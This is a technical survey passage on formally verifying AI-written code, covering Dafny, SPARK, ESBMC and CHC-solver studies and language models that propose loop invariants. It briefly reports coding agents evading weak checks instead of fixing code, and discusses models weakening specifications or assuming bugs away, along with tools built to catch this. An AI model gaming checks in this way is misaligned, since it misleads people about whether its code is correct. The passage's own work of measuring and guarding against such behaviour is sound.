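Some agent-written code states its assumptions about outside data. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests in four language groups. The libraries that agents imported most often included Zod for TypeScript, in 313 pull requests, and Pydantic for Python, in 279. Both check at run time that data has a declared structure. If a program declares that a quantity in a service's response is a non-negative integer and validates the response, the code after the check can rely on that. Because the declaration is already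 in the program, a front end that supported Pydantic could turn it into a summary without a separate model for every service.

Most other libraries have no such declarations. Overall, 29.5% of the pull requests added at least one import, with large differences between languages:

| Language | Pull requests | Any new import | Standard library | External library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 7,480 | 40.0% | 11.1% | 38.1% |
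| Python | 7,190 | 37.8% | 33.1% | 26.6% |
| Go | 10,107 | 12.6% | 12.3% | 3.2% |
| C# | 1,983 | 45.5% | 37.5% | 37.2% |

These figures understate how much the code depends on libraries, because Twist and Zhang counted only new import statements and so missed changes that call libraries the file already imports. Go code relies mainly on the standard library, which seems to make Go the easiest of these languages to model. However, the Go pull requests come from only 242 repositories, so a few busy projects may dominate the result.

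Across all four groups, agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, too many to model by hand. But only 1.3% of the pull requests added a new dependency, so a team that modelled the libraries its own project already uses could reuse those models for most later changes, as long as it updated them whenever a library's behaviour changed.

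## What has been proved about AI-written code

The published measurements on AI-written code come from deductive verifiers and bounded model checkers, with success rates ranging from 15% to 100%. Part of that spread comes from differences between the tools, but much of it comes from differences in the properties being checked. In some studies, the AI system wrote those properties itself.

### Where the properties come from

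Suppose an AI system writes a function that should return the largest number in a list. The obligations on it can have different origins:

| Origin | Example | What a proof can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The programming language | Every index is in bounds | A wrong result |
| The AI system | The result is at least 0 | Any error the assertion is too weak to exclude |
| A person | The result is in the list, and no element is larger | A mistake in the specification |
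| Nobody | The function leaves the list unchanged | Everything, because there is no obligation |

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an existing pipeline in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in deductive verifier. A compiler then translates the programs into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the model, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs for HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The example in the pipeline's prompt also had no postcondition, only a list of expected test results, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Dafny had still proved that the programs without postconditions terminate and that their operations are well defined, but for most of them it had proved nothing about the result.

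A postcondition doesn't help much if it is too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function for the largest number that always returns 0, with the postcondition that the result is at least 0. As clauses, with M(r) meaning that the function can return r, this is

- r = 0 → M(r)
- M(r) ∧ r < 0 → false

The definition r ≥ 0 solves the clauses, so a CHC solver would return "safe" at once, although the correct result for the list [5, 3, 7] is 7. Weak properties tend to have easy invariants, so a high proof rate on properties chosen by an AI system may partly reflect the weakness of those properties.

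In a second pipeline, Vempaty and colleagues had separate agents write the specification and the code, and required at least one postcondition to refer to the specification. Dafny accepted the programs, and a compiler translated them into Rust. Of these verified programs, 11.5% failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. Translation errors or faulty tests could explain some of the failures, but specifications that don't match the task seem the most likely cause.

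### Security software in SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports the largest set of proofs. Coding agents, using GPT-5.5 at first and Claude Opus 4.8 later, wrote cryptography and network software in SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for verification. They also wrote the contracts and loop invariants, and revised the code and annotations until the deductive verifier GNATprove accepted everything. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proof steps. The collection also contains a hash map that a person wrote.

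| Part | Lines of code | Obligations | Obligations per 1,000 lines | Functional correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | 33,100 | 34,820 | 1,050 | SHA-2, SHA-3, AES, X25519 |
| Key exchange for VPNs (IKEv2) | 6,700 | 2,039 | 300 | – |
| TLS 1.3 and chat client | 15,000 | 3,496 | 230 | – |
| Certificate authority | 17,300 | 2,696 | 160 | parsing only |
| SSH transport | 3,800 | 1,190 | 310 | – |
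| Hash map, human-written | 1,800 | 5,039 | 2,800 | all of it |

GNATprove discharged all 49,280 obligations, of which 44,241 concern code the agents wrote. For most modules, the proofs show only that the code has no run-time errors. GNATprove also proved that the hash functions, the encryption standard AES and the key-exchange function X25519 match their mathematical models. The number of obligations depends heavily on how much is specified. For example, the hash map has 2% of the code but 10% of the obligations.

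The study also suggests that such proofs now take much less human time. A junior developer needed about six weeks to write a comparable version of FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers, and to prove it free of run-time errors. The agent's version took about six hours of supervision. Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative.

The SMT solvers behind GNATprove could not prove two kinds of lemma. One kind concerned byte positions in ML-KEM, which is also a quantum-resistant scheme. The other was an identity about transposing an 8×8 matrix of bits in AES. An agent proved both in the interactive prover Isabelle.

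These proofs don't count as automatic discharge if an agent had to supply an invariant. A CHC solver might be able to find some of those invariants. *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK* (Cramer and McIntyre, 2025) gives a SPARK example in which a loop doubles X by adding 2 to Result in each iteration, and the programmer supplies the invariants Result = 2·Count and Count < X. This is the s = 2n loop from the first section with different variable names, and several CHC methods can find its invariant. Other obligations may need no invariant because they concern straight-line code.

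Philipp doesn't say how many of the obligations belong to either group. None of the CHC front ends described earlier accepts Ada. The bounds checks in the protocol code look like the best candidates for a CHC solver. A proof about X25519 requires multiplying variables modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19, which linear integer arithmetic doesn't cover.

### Correct proofs of wrong specifications

The SSH module contained a serious bug although GNATprove had discharged every obligation. SSH derives its encryption keys by hashing four values joined end to end:

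- **Standard:** K, H, X, session identifier
- **Agent's code:** K, X, H, session identifier

K is the shared secret, H is a hash of the key exchange, and X is a letter that identifies the key to derive. Swapping H and X doesn't change the total length, so every array access stays in bounds. The handshake still worked because that stage uses only H. The error appeared when OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation, exchanged the first encrypted packet with the agent's program. Two copies of the agent's program would have communicated without error, because both would have derived the same wrong keys.

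A functional-correctness proof would have caught the swap only if the specification had the right order. If the agent had misread the standard and written the same wrong order into both the specification and the code, GNATprove would have proved that the code matched the specification.

In the agent's FrodoKEM code, the encoding routine put two bits of the message into each coefficient, which is correct for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. The proofs passed, as did the official test vectors for the smallest version. Only the test vectors for the larger versions revealed the mistake. An agent also sometimes evaded a weak check instead of fixing the code, so human review was still necessary.

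A CHC solver would have missed both bugs for the same reason. It searches for invariants automatically, which removes the need to write annotations inside the code, but someone must still compare the specification with the standard.

### Contracts that only the callers keep

Most AI-written code has no contracts. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring pattern in AI-written code in which a function depends on a condition that it neither checks nor states, but that every caller in the project happens to satisfy. The paper gives no count, and plenty of human-written C works the same way, so the pattern may not be specific to AI.

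Their example uses a function from VibeOS, a small operating system that its developer wrote with substantial help from AI. They added the surrounding packet parser themselves. Here is a simplified version in Python notation, with positions in a buffer instead of pointers:

```
def read_u32(buf, p):        # combines four bytes into a number
    return (buf[p] + 2**8 * buf[p+1]
            + 2**16 * buf[p+2] + 2**24 * buf[p+3])

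def parse_packet(buf, size):
    if size < 8 or read_u32(buf, 0) != MAGIC: return 0
    c = read_u32(buf, 4)
    if 8 + 4*c > size: return 0
    total = 0
    for i in range(c):
        total += read_u32(buf, 8 + 4*i)
    return total
```

The function `read_u32` needs four readable bytes but doesn't check for them. BMC-Agent, a tool that combines language models with bounded model checkers, recovers this contract from the C version in several steps:

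1. A language model proposes the precondition that the pointer isn't null.
2. The bounded model checker CBMC finds a counterexample in which the pointer is valid but fewer than four bytes follow, so the last read is out of bounds.
3. BMC-Agent finds no caller in the project that can pass such a pointer, so it doesn't report a bug.
4. The language model strengthens the precondition to "four bytes are readable". Before accepting it, BMC-Agent checks that the known callers satisfy it. Otherwise the model could make a real bug disappear by assuming it away.
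5. CBMC proves the function safe under the new precondition, which now becomes an obligation for every caller.

The language model supplied the contract here. With clauses for the whole program, a CHC solver could find it alone. Let Pre(p, size) mean that the program can call `read_u32` at position p in a buffer of that size, and let Loop(i, c, size) describe the loop:

- **First call:** size ≥ 8 → Pre(0, size)
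- **Second call:** size ≥ 8 → Pre(4, size)
- **Loop start:** c ≥ 0 ∧ 8 + 4c ≤ size → Loop(0, c, size)
- **Call in the loop:** Loop(i, c, size) ∧ i < c → Pre(8 + 4i, size)
- **Loop step:** Loop(i, c, size) ∧ i < c → Loop(i + 1, c, size)
- **Obligation:** Pre(p, size) ∧ (p < 0 ∨ p + 4 > size) → false

The value c comes from the packet, so the clauses allow any non-negative number. One solution is

- Pre(p, size) = (0 ≤ p ∧ p + 4 ≤ size)
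- Loop(i, c, size) = (0 ≤ i ∧ 8 + 4c ≤ size)

Every clause follows directly except the one for the call in the loop. There, i < c means i + 1 ≤ c, so the read ends at 8 + 4i + 4 = 8 + 4(i + 1) ≤ 8 + 4c ≤ size.

All the clauses are linear and stay within LIA, and the invariants are short conjunctions, so CHC solvers usually handle this kind of problem well. The proof covers packets of any length. The check in step 4 is unnecessary because the clauses for the calls require Pre to hold for every position that a caller can pass.

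The result changes if code outside the project can call `read_u32`. The clauses then need one more line:

size ≥ 0 → Pre(p, size)

Now "false" follows with p = 0 and size = 3. Whether this is a bug depends on the function's contract with outside callers, which isn't in the code. In C, `parse_packet` has a similar gap because callers pass the pointer and size separately. The clauses above treat `size` as the buffer's true length, but a caller could pass 100 with an 8-byte buffer. To rule this out, someone has to state that callers pass the true size.

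Sun and colleagues ran BMC-Agent on 600 functions from VibeOS. The tool reported 43 possible bugs, and they read the source and confirmed 21 of them, in 13 functions. One confirmed bug could make the program loader write past the end of the memory it had reserved. They also confirmed seven defects in Claude's C Compiler, which is about 50,000 lines of mostly AI-written Rust. They don't say how many of the 600 functions passed, so a proof rate can't be calculated from these results.

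BMC-Agent was compared with FM-Agent, in which a language model judges the code without a solver. FM-Agent found 20 confirmed bugs in VibeOS, including six where a function did not behave as documented or did things in the wrong order. For instance, a sound driver reported success after failing partway through. BMC-Agent found no bugs of this kind. A model checker can detect a false report of success only if a contract defines what the return value means.

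### Assertions that the AI system writes

The tool Viverra asks the language model for the missing properties along with the code. Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026), in *VIVERRA*, had GPT-5.1 write C programs for 17 tasks, such as solving a sudoku and filtering a log file, and add assertions to each program. The bounded model checkers CBMC and ESBMC then checked these, with a limit of 60 seconds per assertion:

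| Outcome | Assertions |
|---|---|
| Verified within the bound | 474 |
| Verified if earlier assertions hold | 5 |
| Not verified | 35 |
| Total | 514 |

One program accounts for 14 of the 35 failures, and without it the success rate would be higher than 92%. Wu and colleagues found no errors in that program's logic and attribute its failures to how the checker approximates some operators.

These results apply to a smaller version of each program. Before the check, the language model lowers the constants in the code so that no loop runs more than five times. The sorting task, for example, allows up to 100 numbers, but a loop in the reduced version can read only five. An assertion can therefore hold in the reduced version and fail in the program the user receives. Suppose a program counted its swaps in a signed 8-bit variable, which holds at most 127. Sorting five numbers by swapping neighbours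 takes at most 10 swaps, but sorting 100 can take 4,950, which would overflow the variable.

The assertions also differ greatly in what they prove. For the sorting program, the model first wrote in English that the reported number of swaps is correct and that the array ends up in order. The assertion for the swaps compares two variables immediately after the program copies one into the other, so it would pass even if the loop never counted anything. The assertion about order is much stronger, although a program that filled the array with zeros would also pass it.

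A CHC solver working on the original program would trivially prove the assertion about swaps. The assertion about order would be much harder to prove, because it needs an invariant relating pairs of array elements, as does the selection sort in the section on memory. The 92% is therefore a poor guide to what a CHC solver could prove.

### How often ESBMC reaches a verdict

The previous studies adapted the code or the annotations to the verifier. Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, instead ran ESBMC on VulBench-CPP, a data set of 8,918 C++ solutions to programming-contest problems. Three open-weight models wrote 7,223 of the programs, and people wrote the other 1,695. ESBMC checked each program for up to 60 seconds, with loops unrolled ten times, for run-time errors such as overflows, invalid memory accesses and memory leaks.

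ESBMC reached a verdict on only 21.7% of the programs as written. A single line caused much of the trouble. Many contest programs include a header file called `bits/stdc++.h`, which brings in the whole standard library at once and conflicts with ESBMC's own models of that library. Replacing this line and making two other small edits raised the share to 39.9%:

| Author | Programs | Verdict, as written | Verdict, after edits | No violation found | Violation found |
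|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 2,238 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 356 | 389 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 2,496 | 26.4% | 38.8% | 448 | 520 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 2,489 | 16.5% | 34.1% | 299 | 549 |
| People | 1,695 | 7.1% | 58.9% | 398 | 600 |

The human programs looked by far the hardest to verify before the edits and the easiest after them. The edits don't change what a program does, so the original ranking was mainly due to a header file. After the edits, verification still timed out on 34% of all programs, and 26% still failed to parse.

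ESBMC found no violation in 1,103 (15%) of the AI-written programs. These results aren't full proofs, because Mahmud and colleagues switched off the check that reports whether a loop could run past the bound. One program from Gemma passed although its loop can run more than 2³¹ times and overflow a counter. The program's ordinary tests exposed the overflow when run with a sanitizer, a compiler option that adds run-time checks for such errors. A CHC solver could have timed out on this program, but a correct one would not have reported it safe.

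Many reported violations are doubtful as well. ESBMC lets a program read any input, whereas the contest problems limit their inputs in English. In another program from Gemma, ESBMC reported that n − 1 overflows when n is the smallest 32-bit integer. No public test supplies this value. The program would also stop before computing n − 1, because it first creates a vector with n elements, and the standard library throws an exception for a negative size. Overflow accounts for 1,261 of the 2,058 programs with a reported violation, so a few preconditions on the inputs might remove a large share of the reports.

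A comparison of AI and human code also depends on the tool. Among programs that compiled, sanitizers found errors in 9.3% of the AI-written ones and 2.6% of the human-written ones. ESBMC reported violations in 57% of the AI-written programs and 60% of the human-written programs on which it reached a verdict. The sanitizer results are stronger evidence because the errors occurred in actual runs. However, they cover three models that are old by 2026 standards, so they are weak evidence about the code current models write.

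*Decalage* (2026), which studies C++ functions written by small language models, had similar trouble with library code. Most of the violations that ESBMC reported were in its own models of the C++ library, not in the generated functions. The study also left out functions that ESBMC's front end couldn't handle. A CHC-based verifier needs library models too, so it could fail in the same places.

### A test of Horn clause solvers on AI-written code

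No published study appears to have run a CHC-based verifier on AI-written code and counted the obligations it discharged. Such a study could use VibeOS, which is written in C, and Claude's C Compiler, which is written in Rust, since both languages have CHC front ends. It could also use VulBench-CPP, which has AI-written and human-written solutions to the same tasks that SeaHorn might be able to read through LLVM.

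Such a study should begin with the run-time-error obligations, because they require no specification. It also needs to count all obligations independently of the verifier, or code that the front end rejects would drop out of the results. Sanitizers insert a check wherever an operation they cover could go wrong, so researchers could get a rough total by counting these checks in every program, including those the verifier can't parse.

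They could then compare several runs on the same obligations:

| Run | What it measures |
|---|---|
| SMT solver, with "true" as the invariant of every loop | Obligations that need no invariant |
| CHC solver, each function alone with arbitrary inputs | Obligations that follow from the function itself |
| CHC solver, whole program from its entry point | Obligations that depend on what callers do |
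| Bounded model checker, same time limit | Proofs and bugs that need no invariant search |

The run with "true" is needed because many checks may be easy. If a program tests an index immediately before using it, an SMT solver can discharge the obligation without knowing anything about the loop. Only obligations that fail this run but pass with a CHC solver show that the search for invariants helped.

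The difference between the two CHC runs would show how common the `read_u32` pattern is. The same runs on human-written programs would show whether it is more common in AI-written code. Researchers should check the solutions and counterexamples as described earlier, and insert known bugs into some programs to find out whether the front end omits obligations.

Calls to libraries without source code need separate treatment. *Verification Modulo Tested Library Contracts* (Uppar, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) presents one option, Dualis, which is built around CHC solvers. Dualis infers contracts for the library functions that a program calls, proves the program correct assuming these contracts hold, and tests the library against them.

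In one example from Uppar and colleagues, a program puts non-negative numbers into a set, removes them one by one, and asserts that their sum is non-negative. Dualis can infer a contract saying that the removal call returns a non-negative number in this program, although that is false for sets in general. Its simplest configurations need no suggestions from a person or language model, but the contract has only passed tests, so a study should report these results separately from full proofs. Their evaluation used programs that call open-source data-structure libraries and did not examine AI-written code.

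Researchers could use Viverra's 514 assertions to extend the study to functional correctness, this time with the original loop limits. They would first have to remove the assertions that establish almost nothing. To do this, they could introduce small errors into each program, such as deleting the line that counts swaps, and discard any assertion that still holds in every altered version.

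## Language models as suppliers of invariants

When a CHC solver runs out of time on a safe program, it may be missing just one formula, such as the bound i ≤ n in the s = 2n loop. A language model can guess that formula from the source code, and an SMT solver can check the guess. An obligation proved this way doesn't count as discharged automatically, but the proof is as reliable as one the CHC solver finds alone, provided the tool checks everything the model contributes.

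### Why a wrong guess is harmless

Suppose a model proposes i ≤ n for the s = 2n loop. A tool can then replace the original problem with two smaller ones. Both keep the start and step clauses but have different queries:

- **Is the candidate true?** Inv(n, i, s) ∧ i > n → false
- **Does it help?** Inv(n, i, s) ∧ i ≤ n ∧ i ≥ n ∧ s ≠ 2n → false

The definition i ≤ n solves the first problem and s = 2i solves the second, so the solver no longer has to find both facts together.

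If the model proposes i < n instead, the second problem becomes trivial, because i < n and i ≥ n contradict each other. But the first problem is now to check whether i ≥ n can ever hold, and it does at the start when n = 0. The tool therefore rejects the candidate, and the only harm is the time spent checking it.

*Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for C programs in general, a verifier can soundly use a candidate invariant inserted at a loop as an assumption. If the verifier proves the candidate, and proves the assertion under the assumption, the assertion holds. If the assertion fails under the assumption, it also fails in the original program, even if the candidate was wrong, because an assumption can only remove runs. The two checks don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel.

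### Filtering candidates with Houdini

Models often propose several facts at once, and some of them are wrong. Houdini, an algorithm Cormac Flanagan and Rustan Leino published in 2001, keeps the largest subset that is inductive. Flux eliminates template instances in much the same way, but Houdini's candidates can come from any source. Suppose a model proposes s = 2i, i ≤ n, n ≤ 100 and i ≤ 100 for the s = 2n loop.

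1. Houdini defines Inv as the conjunction of all four. The start clause fails for n = 500, so Houdini removes n ≤ 100.
2. The step clause now fails for n = 200, i = 100, s = 200, because the next i is 101. Houdini removes i ≤ 100, which was safe only as long as n ≤ 100 was there too.
3. The remaining two facts pass both clauses, and together they imply the assertion.

As long as Inv contains an entire inductive subset, each Houdini iteration keeps all of that subset's members.

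The result may still be too weak. If the model proposes only s ≤ 2n and i ≤ n, Houdini removes s ≤ 2n because it is not inductive, even though it holds on every run. As with Flux's templates, Houdini can handle a loop with phases only if one of the candidates contains the necessary disjunction.

### HornCraft: summaries of many steps

HornCraft, which Jiang published in October 2026, uses a language model to look for proofs and counterexamples. It first runs Spacer for ten seconds. If that doesn't solve the problem, the model reads the clauses and proposes candidates in batches. HornCraft filters candidate parts of an invariant with Houdini and separately checks proposed summaries of many steps. The model can also start another short Spacer run that builds on everything proved so far.

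The summaries make long counterexamples manageable. In the 1,000-step example from the first section, where x grows by two for 500 iterations and then stays constant, a third variable, p, counts from 0 to 999 and then returns to 0. For the first phase, the model proposes a summary of two iterations:

0 ≤ p ≤ 498 ∧ p′ = p + 2 ∧ i′ = i + 2 ∧ x′ = x + 4

HornCraft has to confirm that the loop can make this move from every state the summary covers. That requires a middle state, and searching for one would add a quantifier to the formula. The model therefore also supplies the middle state, (p + 1, i + 1, x + 2), so the SMT solver only has to check two ordinary iterations. If the model had written p ≤ 499, the check would have failed at p = 499, because the second iteration would belong to the next phase and x would grow by two instead of four. HornCraft passes such failures back to the model.

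Two summaries of two iterations give one of four, and so on up to 256. Since 500 = 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 16 + 4, six summaries cover the first phase, and the second phase works the same way. The final check then has only two steps, written here as (p, i, x):

(0, 0, 0) → (500, 500, 1000) → (0, 1000, 1000)

A certified summary may omit possible moves but never includes an impossible one, so any violation it leads to is real. Golem's relations include every possible move but may also include impossible ones, which makes them suitable for proofs instead. LoAT's closed forms are more like HornCraft's summaries, although HornCraft's also cover nonlinear clauses.

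With the same 30-minute limit, HornCraft settled 228 of the 260 integer problems that Spacer had left open. The table also gives the results without summaries:

| Clauses | Problems | With summaries | Without summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 202 | 148 safe, 38 unsafe | 146 safe, 17 unsafe |
| Nonlinear | 58 | 38 safe, 4 unsafe | 34 safe, 5 unsafe |
| Total | 260 | 186 safe, 42 unsafe | 180 safe, 22 unsafe |

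The summaries nearly doubled the number of problems proved unsafe, and the whole gain was on linear clauses. Jiang ran each configuration only once, so the small difference in safe problems may be due to chance.

Some of HornCraft's advantage over Spacer comes from this choice of problems. LoAT, which uses no language model, settled 150 of the linear problems, compared with 186 for HornCraft. But HornCraft settled 45 of the 52 that LoAT left open, and 26 of the 40 problems with no known answer in the competition.

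Jiang also built 49 problems with especially long or branching derivations. Spacer solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with up to four disks within 30 minutes, while HornCraft solved it with up to 20. In one encoding, HornCraft's 20-disk proof has 82 steps, which represent about 2.1 million applications of the original clauses.

The model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort. Solved problems took a median of 105 seconds with linear clauses and 384 seconds with nonlinear ones, and the model accounted for most of that time. A typical nonlinear problem used 1.9 million input tokens, twenty times as many as a linear one, though most came from a cache. The evaluation covers only integer arithmetic, not arrays, bit-vectors or algebraic data types.

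### Invariants for C programs

Other tools apply the same scheme to C programs without using Horn clauses. In Quokka, the language model proposes one invariant per program, and the verifier UAutomizer performs the two checks. Wei and colleagues tested it on 866 SV-COMP programs with loops.

Invariants from GPT-5.2 led to verdicts on 21 programs that UAutomizer couldn't settle alone in 60 seconds, but on only one when the limit was 500 seconds. Generating eight candidates and using the best one raised the numbers to 25 at 60 seconds and 3 at 500. The model therefore mostly speeds up work that UAutomizer could have finished anyway. It did better on 47 programs that an earlier group had selected because UAutomizer can't settle them within ten minutes, and Quokka settled 24 of those.

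Wei and colleagues also examined 50 attempts that timed out. Only seven invariants were wrong. In 23 cases the model had repeated or nearly repeated the assertion, and in nine it had proposed a trivial invariant, such as a simple bound. For a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to y, the assertion was y² − 2x + y = 0, and the model proposed x = y(y + 1)/2, which is the same statement rearranged and so gives the verifier no new information. In six more cases the assertion itself was false, so no invariant could have proved it.

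Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, tested language models that run on an organisation's own computers, so source code never leaves the organisation. Their tool, VerIbmc, starts with methods that take little computation. It runs the verifier ESBMC alone, then tests every simple comparison between two variables or a variable and a constant as a candidate invariant, and uses a language model only if both fail. ESBMC checks each candidate by k-induction, so the proofs cover any number of loop iterations.

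When the model's proposal fails as a whole, VerIbmc takes it apart:

```
x = 1
y = any integer
while x <= 10:
    y = 10 - x
    x += 1
assert y < 10
```

Here the model may output y = 0 ∧ (x = 1 ∨ x + y = 11). The first part, y = 0, is wrong because y can start with any value, but the second part is inductive. When the loop ends, x is at least 11, so x + y = 11 and therefore y ≤ 0. VerIbmc drops the first part and proves the assertion with the second.

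The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, settled 431 of 499 problems, and a model with 8 billion parameters settled 342. Across all configurations, 189 problems involved no language model. ESBMC settled 114 of them alone, and simple comparisons were enough for the other 75.

CPAchecker, the strongest conventional verifier in the comparison, settled 282 of the 499, but it may have been too weak a baseline. Three of the five benchmark families make up the 316 programs of an earlier tool, LaM4Inv. On these programs, VerIbmc's best configuration settled 305 and CPAchecker 198, while in separate tests by Wei and colleagues, UAutomizer settled 299 within ten seconds without a language model. The two studies may treat integers differently, but the language model's advantage over a good conventional verifier on these programs is probably small. It may be larger on the 50 nonlinear problems, where VerIbmc settled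 41 and CPAchecker eight.

### Better feedback for the model

A model can try again when its invariant fails, but it needs useful feedback. In *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025) gave models the values on which a candidate invariant failed. On 210 integer problems, models of the GPT-4o generation found a correct invariant for up to 78%, but repaired at most 16% of incorrect invariants. Pirzada and colleagues also found that adding counterexamples to the prompt didn't help and often made results worse.

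*Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the mistake in the model's reasoning. In its example, a loop counts j from 1 to m and either adds 1 to a variable a or subtracts 1 from it each time. The assertion is −m ≤ a ≤ m. The model correctly proposes −(j − 1) ≤ a ≤ j − 1 but omits the bound j ≤ m + 1, much as a solver might omit i ≤ n in the s = 2n loop.

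The LORIS tool prompts a language model to write a proof in English and translate the steps into logical implications. In one example, a step reads "j > m, so j = m + 1". An SMT solver rejects this, since j could also be m + 2. LORIS then identifies the failed step to the model, which adds the missing bound.

With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 C programs in at least one of five attempts, compared with 414 for LaM4Inv and 409 for Clause2Inv, a similar tool. About 41% of its successful runs needed feedback. Each success cost $0.038 on average. The checker was Frama-C, a deductive verifier.

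All 460 programs have a single loop and a single function. Most of VerIbmc's problems are also single-loop integer programs, and each problem Akhond and colleagues used describes one loop. Quokka's problems are more varied, with arrays, pointers and several loops or functions. Most of these results therefore come from the kind of program CHC solvers already handle well, and they are weak evidence about code that depends on strings, libraries or services. The benchmarks are also public, so models may have seen some of the programs or their invariants in training, which Pirzada and colleagues did not check.

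### Lemmas about recursive definitions

Language models may add more where solvers are weaker. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Aid in Solving Constraints with Inductive Definitions?*, used them to propose lemmas about lists, trees and recursively defined functions. One example is to prove mult(x, y) = mult(y, x), where the program builds natural numbers from zero and successor and defines multiplication as repeated addition. Induction on x leaves this gap:

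mult(y, succ(x)) = plus(mult(y, x), y)

The definition of mult recurses on its first argument, so this equation doesn't follow directly. The model proposes it as a lemma, and the tool, LLM4Ind, then has to prove it, using further lemmas if necessary. This proof is essential because a model might also propose plus(x, zero) = zero, which contradicts the definition of addition, and anything follows from a contradiction.

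LLM4Ind proved 525 of 706 tasks within 20 minutes each, while the theorem prover Vampire proved 343 and the SMT solver cvc5 proved 293. Racer, the CHC solver for recursive functions, could read only 168 of the tasks. It proved 40 of those, and LLM4Ind proved 134. LLM4Ind's instructions tell the model to rewrite one side of the equation step by step and to propose a lemma wherever a step has no justification. These instructions mattered a great deal, since a simple prompt that only asked for lemmas led to 379 proofs. The full run cost about $4.

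### Letting the model write every annotation

In an alternative design, the language model writes all the annotations, including invariants and lemmas, and a deductive verifier checks them. This design has no invariant search. The agents in the SPARK study worked this way.

Success rates for Dafny have risen quickly. DafnyBench contains programs with their proof annotations removed, and the model must restore them without changing the specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best result rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89%. The 89% figure comes from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), in which at least one of the tested models succeeded on 96.8% of the 782 programs.

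Models at first did worse with Verus, the deductive verifier for Rust, than with Dafny. In *Can LLMs Enable Verification in Mainstream Programming?* (Shefer, Engel et al., 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked to add proofs to existing code and specifications. It succeeded on 86% of the programs in Dafny, 66% in Nagini (a verifier for Python) and 45% in Verus. The three sets contain different programs, but GPT-5 showed a similar gap on 157 identical tasks in the vericoding benchmark, solving 76.4% in Dafny and 30.7% in Verus.

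Newer systems have narrowed this gap, at least on small programs. *KVerus* (2026) completed 251 of 313 Verus tasks that fit in a single file. On parts of larger systems, it completed 50 of 89 tasks from a memory allocator and 52 of 166 from CortenMM, a memory-management system. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) reports that the best combination of model and agent solved over 80% of VeruSAGE, a benchmark of 849 tasks from eight verified Rust projects.

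The strongest result is in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (October 2026), where Claude Opus 5.5 used the proof assistant Lean to prove all 1,325 theorems about a benchmark's Rust programs. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The benchmark's Verus proofs were already public, so the model may have memorized some invariants, but no Lean proofs existed for it to copy.

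### Are CHC solvers still necessary?

These results make a serious case against CHC solvers. A model can write quantified invariants about arrays, which most solvers don't search for, and can invent a lemma when a proof needs one. It can also write the specification. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) describes checking the specification by having Dafny prove the program's test cases from the generated contracts. For a function that returns the largest number in a list, the weak contract "the result is at least 0" would fail such a test, because it doesn't imply that the result for [5, 3, 7] is 7. If a model can do all this for about a dollar, a separate invariant search may seem unnecessary.

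A CHC solver does not edit the program, whereas a language model that adds annotations to a file can also change the code or weaken the specification, so tools have to guard against this. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) includes a component that rejects any change to the program's logic. With this component and two other additions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 86% of DafnyBench, 16 percentage points more than without them. A CHC solver also infers contracts between procedures, such as the one for `read_u32`, from the calls in the program. With a deductive verifier, someone has to write a contract for each procedure and revise it when the callers change.

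Counterexamples are a stronger argument for CHC solvers. When a deductive verifier rejects an annotated program, the cause may be a bug, a weak invariant or a missing lemma. An agent can therefore keep revising its annotations when the assertion itself is false, as Wei and colleagues found in six cases. A CHC solver can instead return a derivation that leads to a failing test. Bounded model checkers also provide counterexamples, so a team could combine one with annotations written by a language model, but the checker would miss failures beyond its bound.

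Repeatability is a limited concern when a language model supplies invariants. Three runs of VerIbmc with its best model settled 428, 431 and 428 problems, and CHC solvers can also be sensitive to tiny changes in a program. Once a model has found an invariant, a project can store it with the code and recheck it without the model. Repeatability matters again when the code changes and the old invariant no longer works. A CHC solution is also easier to trust than a Verus proof, because any suitable SMT solver can check it, whereas a Verus proof can't be rechecked outside Verus.

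A solver costs less per function than a language model for routine obligations. If a project has 10,000 functions and each language model proof costs $1.20, one pass costs $12,000. A solver that takes three minutes per function needs 500 hours on a single core, which is far cheaper. The real difference could be smaller, since many functions need only trivial proofs, and LORIS cost less than four cents per success on simple loops.

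These arguments support using both methods, starting with the one that uses fewer resources, as HornCraft and VerIbmc already do. An SMT solver can first discharge the obligations that need no invariant, and a CHC solver can try the rest for a few minutes. The language model then works only on what remains, such as facts about array contents or recursive functions. The CHC step isn't available for a language without a CHC front end. The language-model approach also limits the choice of language, because the code must be in Dafny, Rust, SPARK or another language that a deductive verifier supports.

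### Writing code to suit the solver

A coding agent could also avoid some difficult proofs by writing the program differently. The evidence is mostly indirect. Agents in the SPARK study revised their code until the prover accepted it, and small edits nearly doubled the share of contest programs on which ESBMC reached a verdict. Neither result shows how much telling an agent to write solver-friendly code would help a CHC solver.

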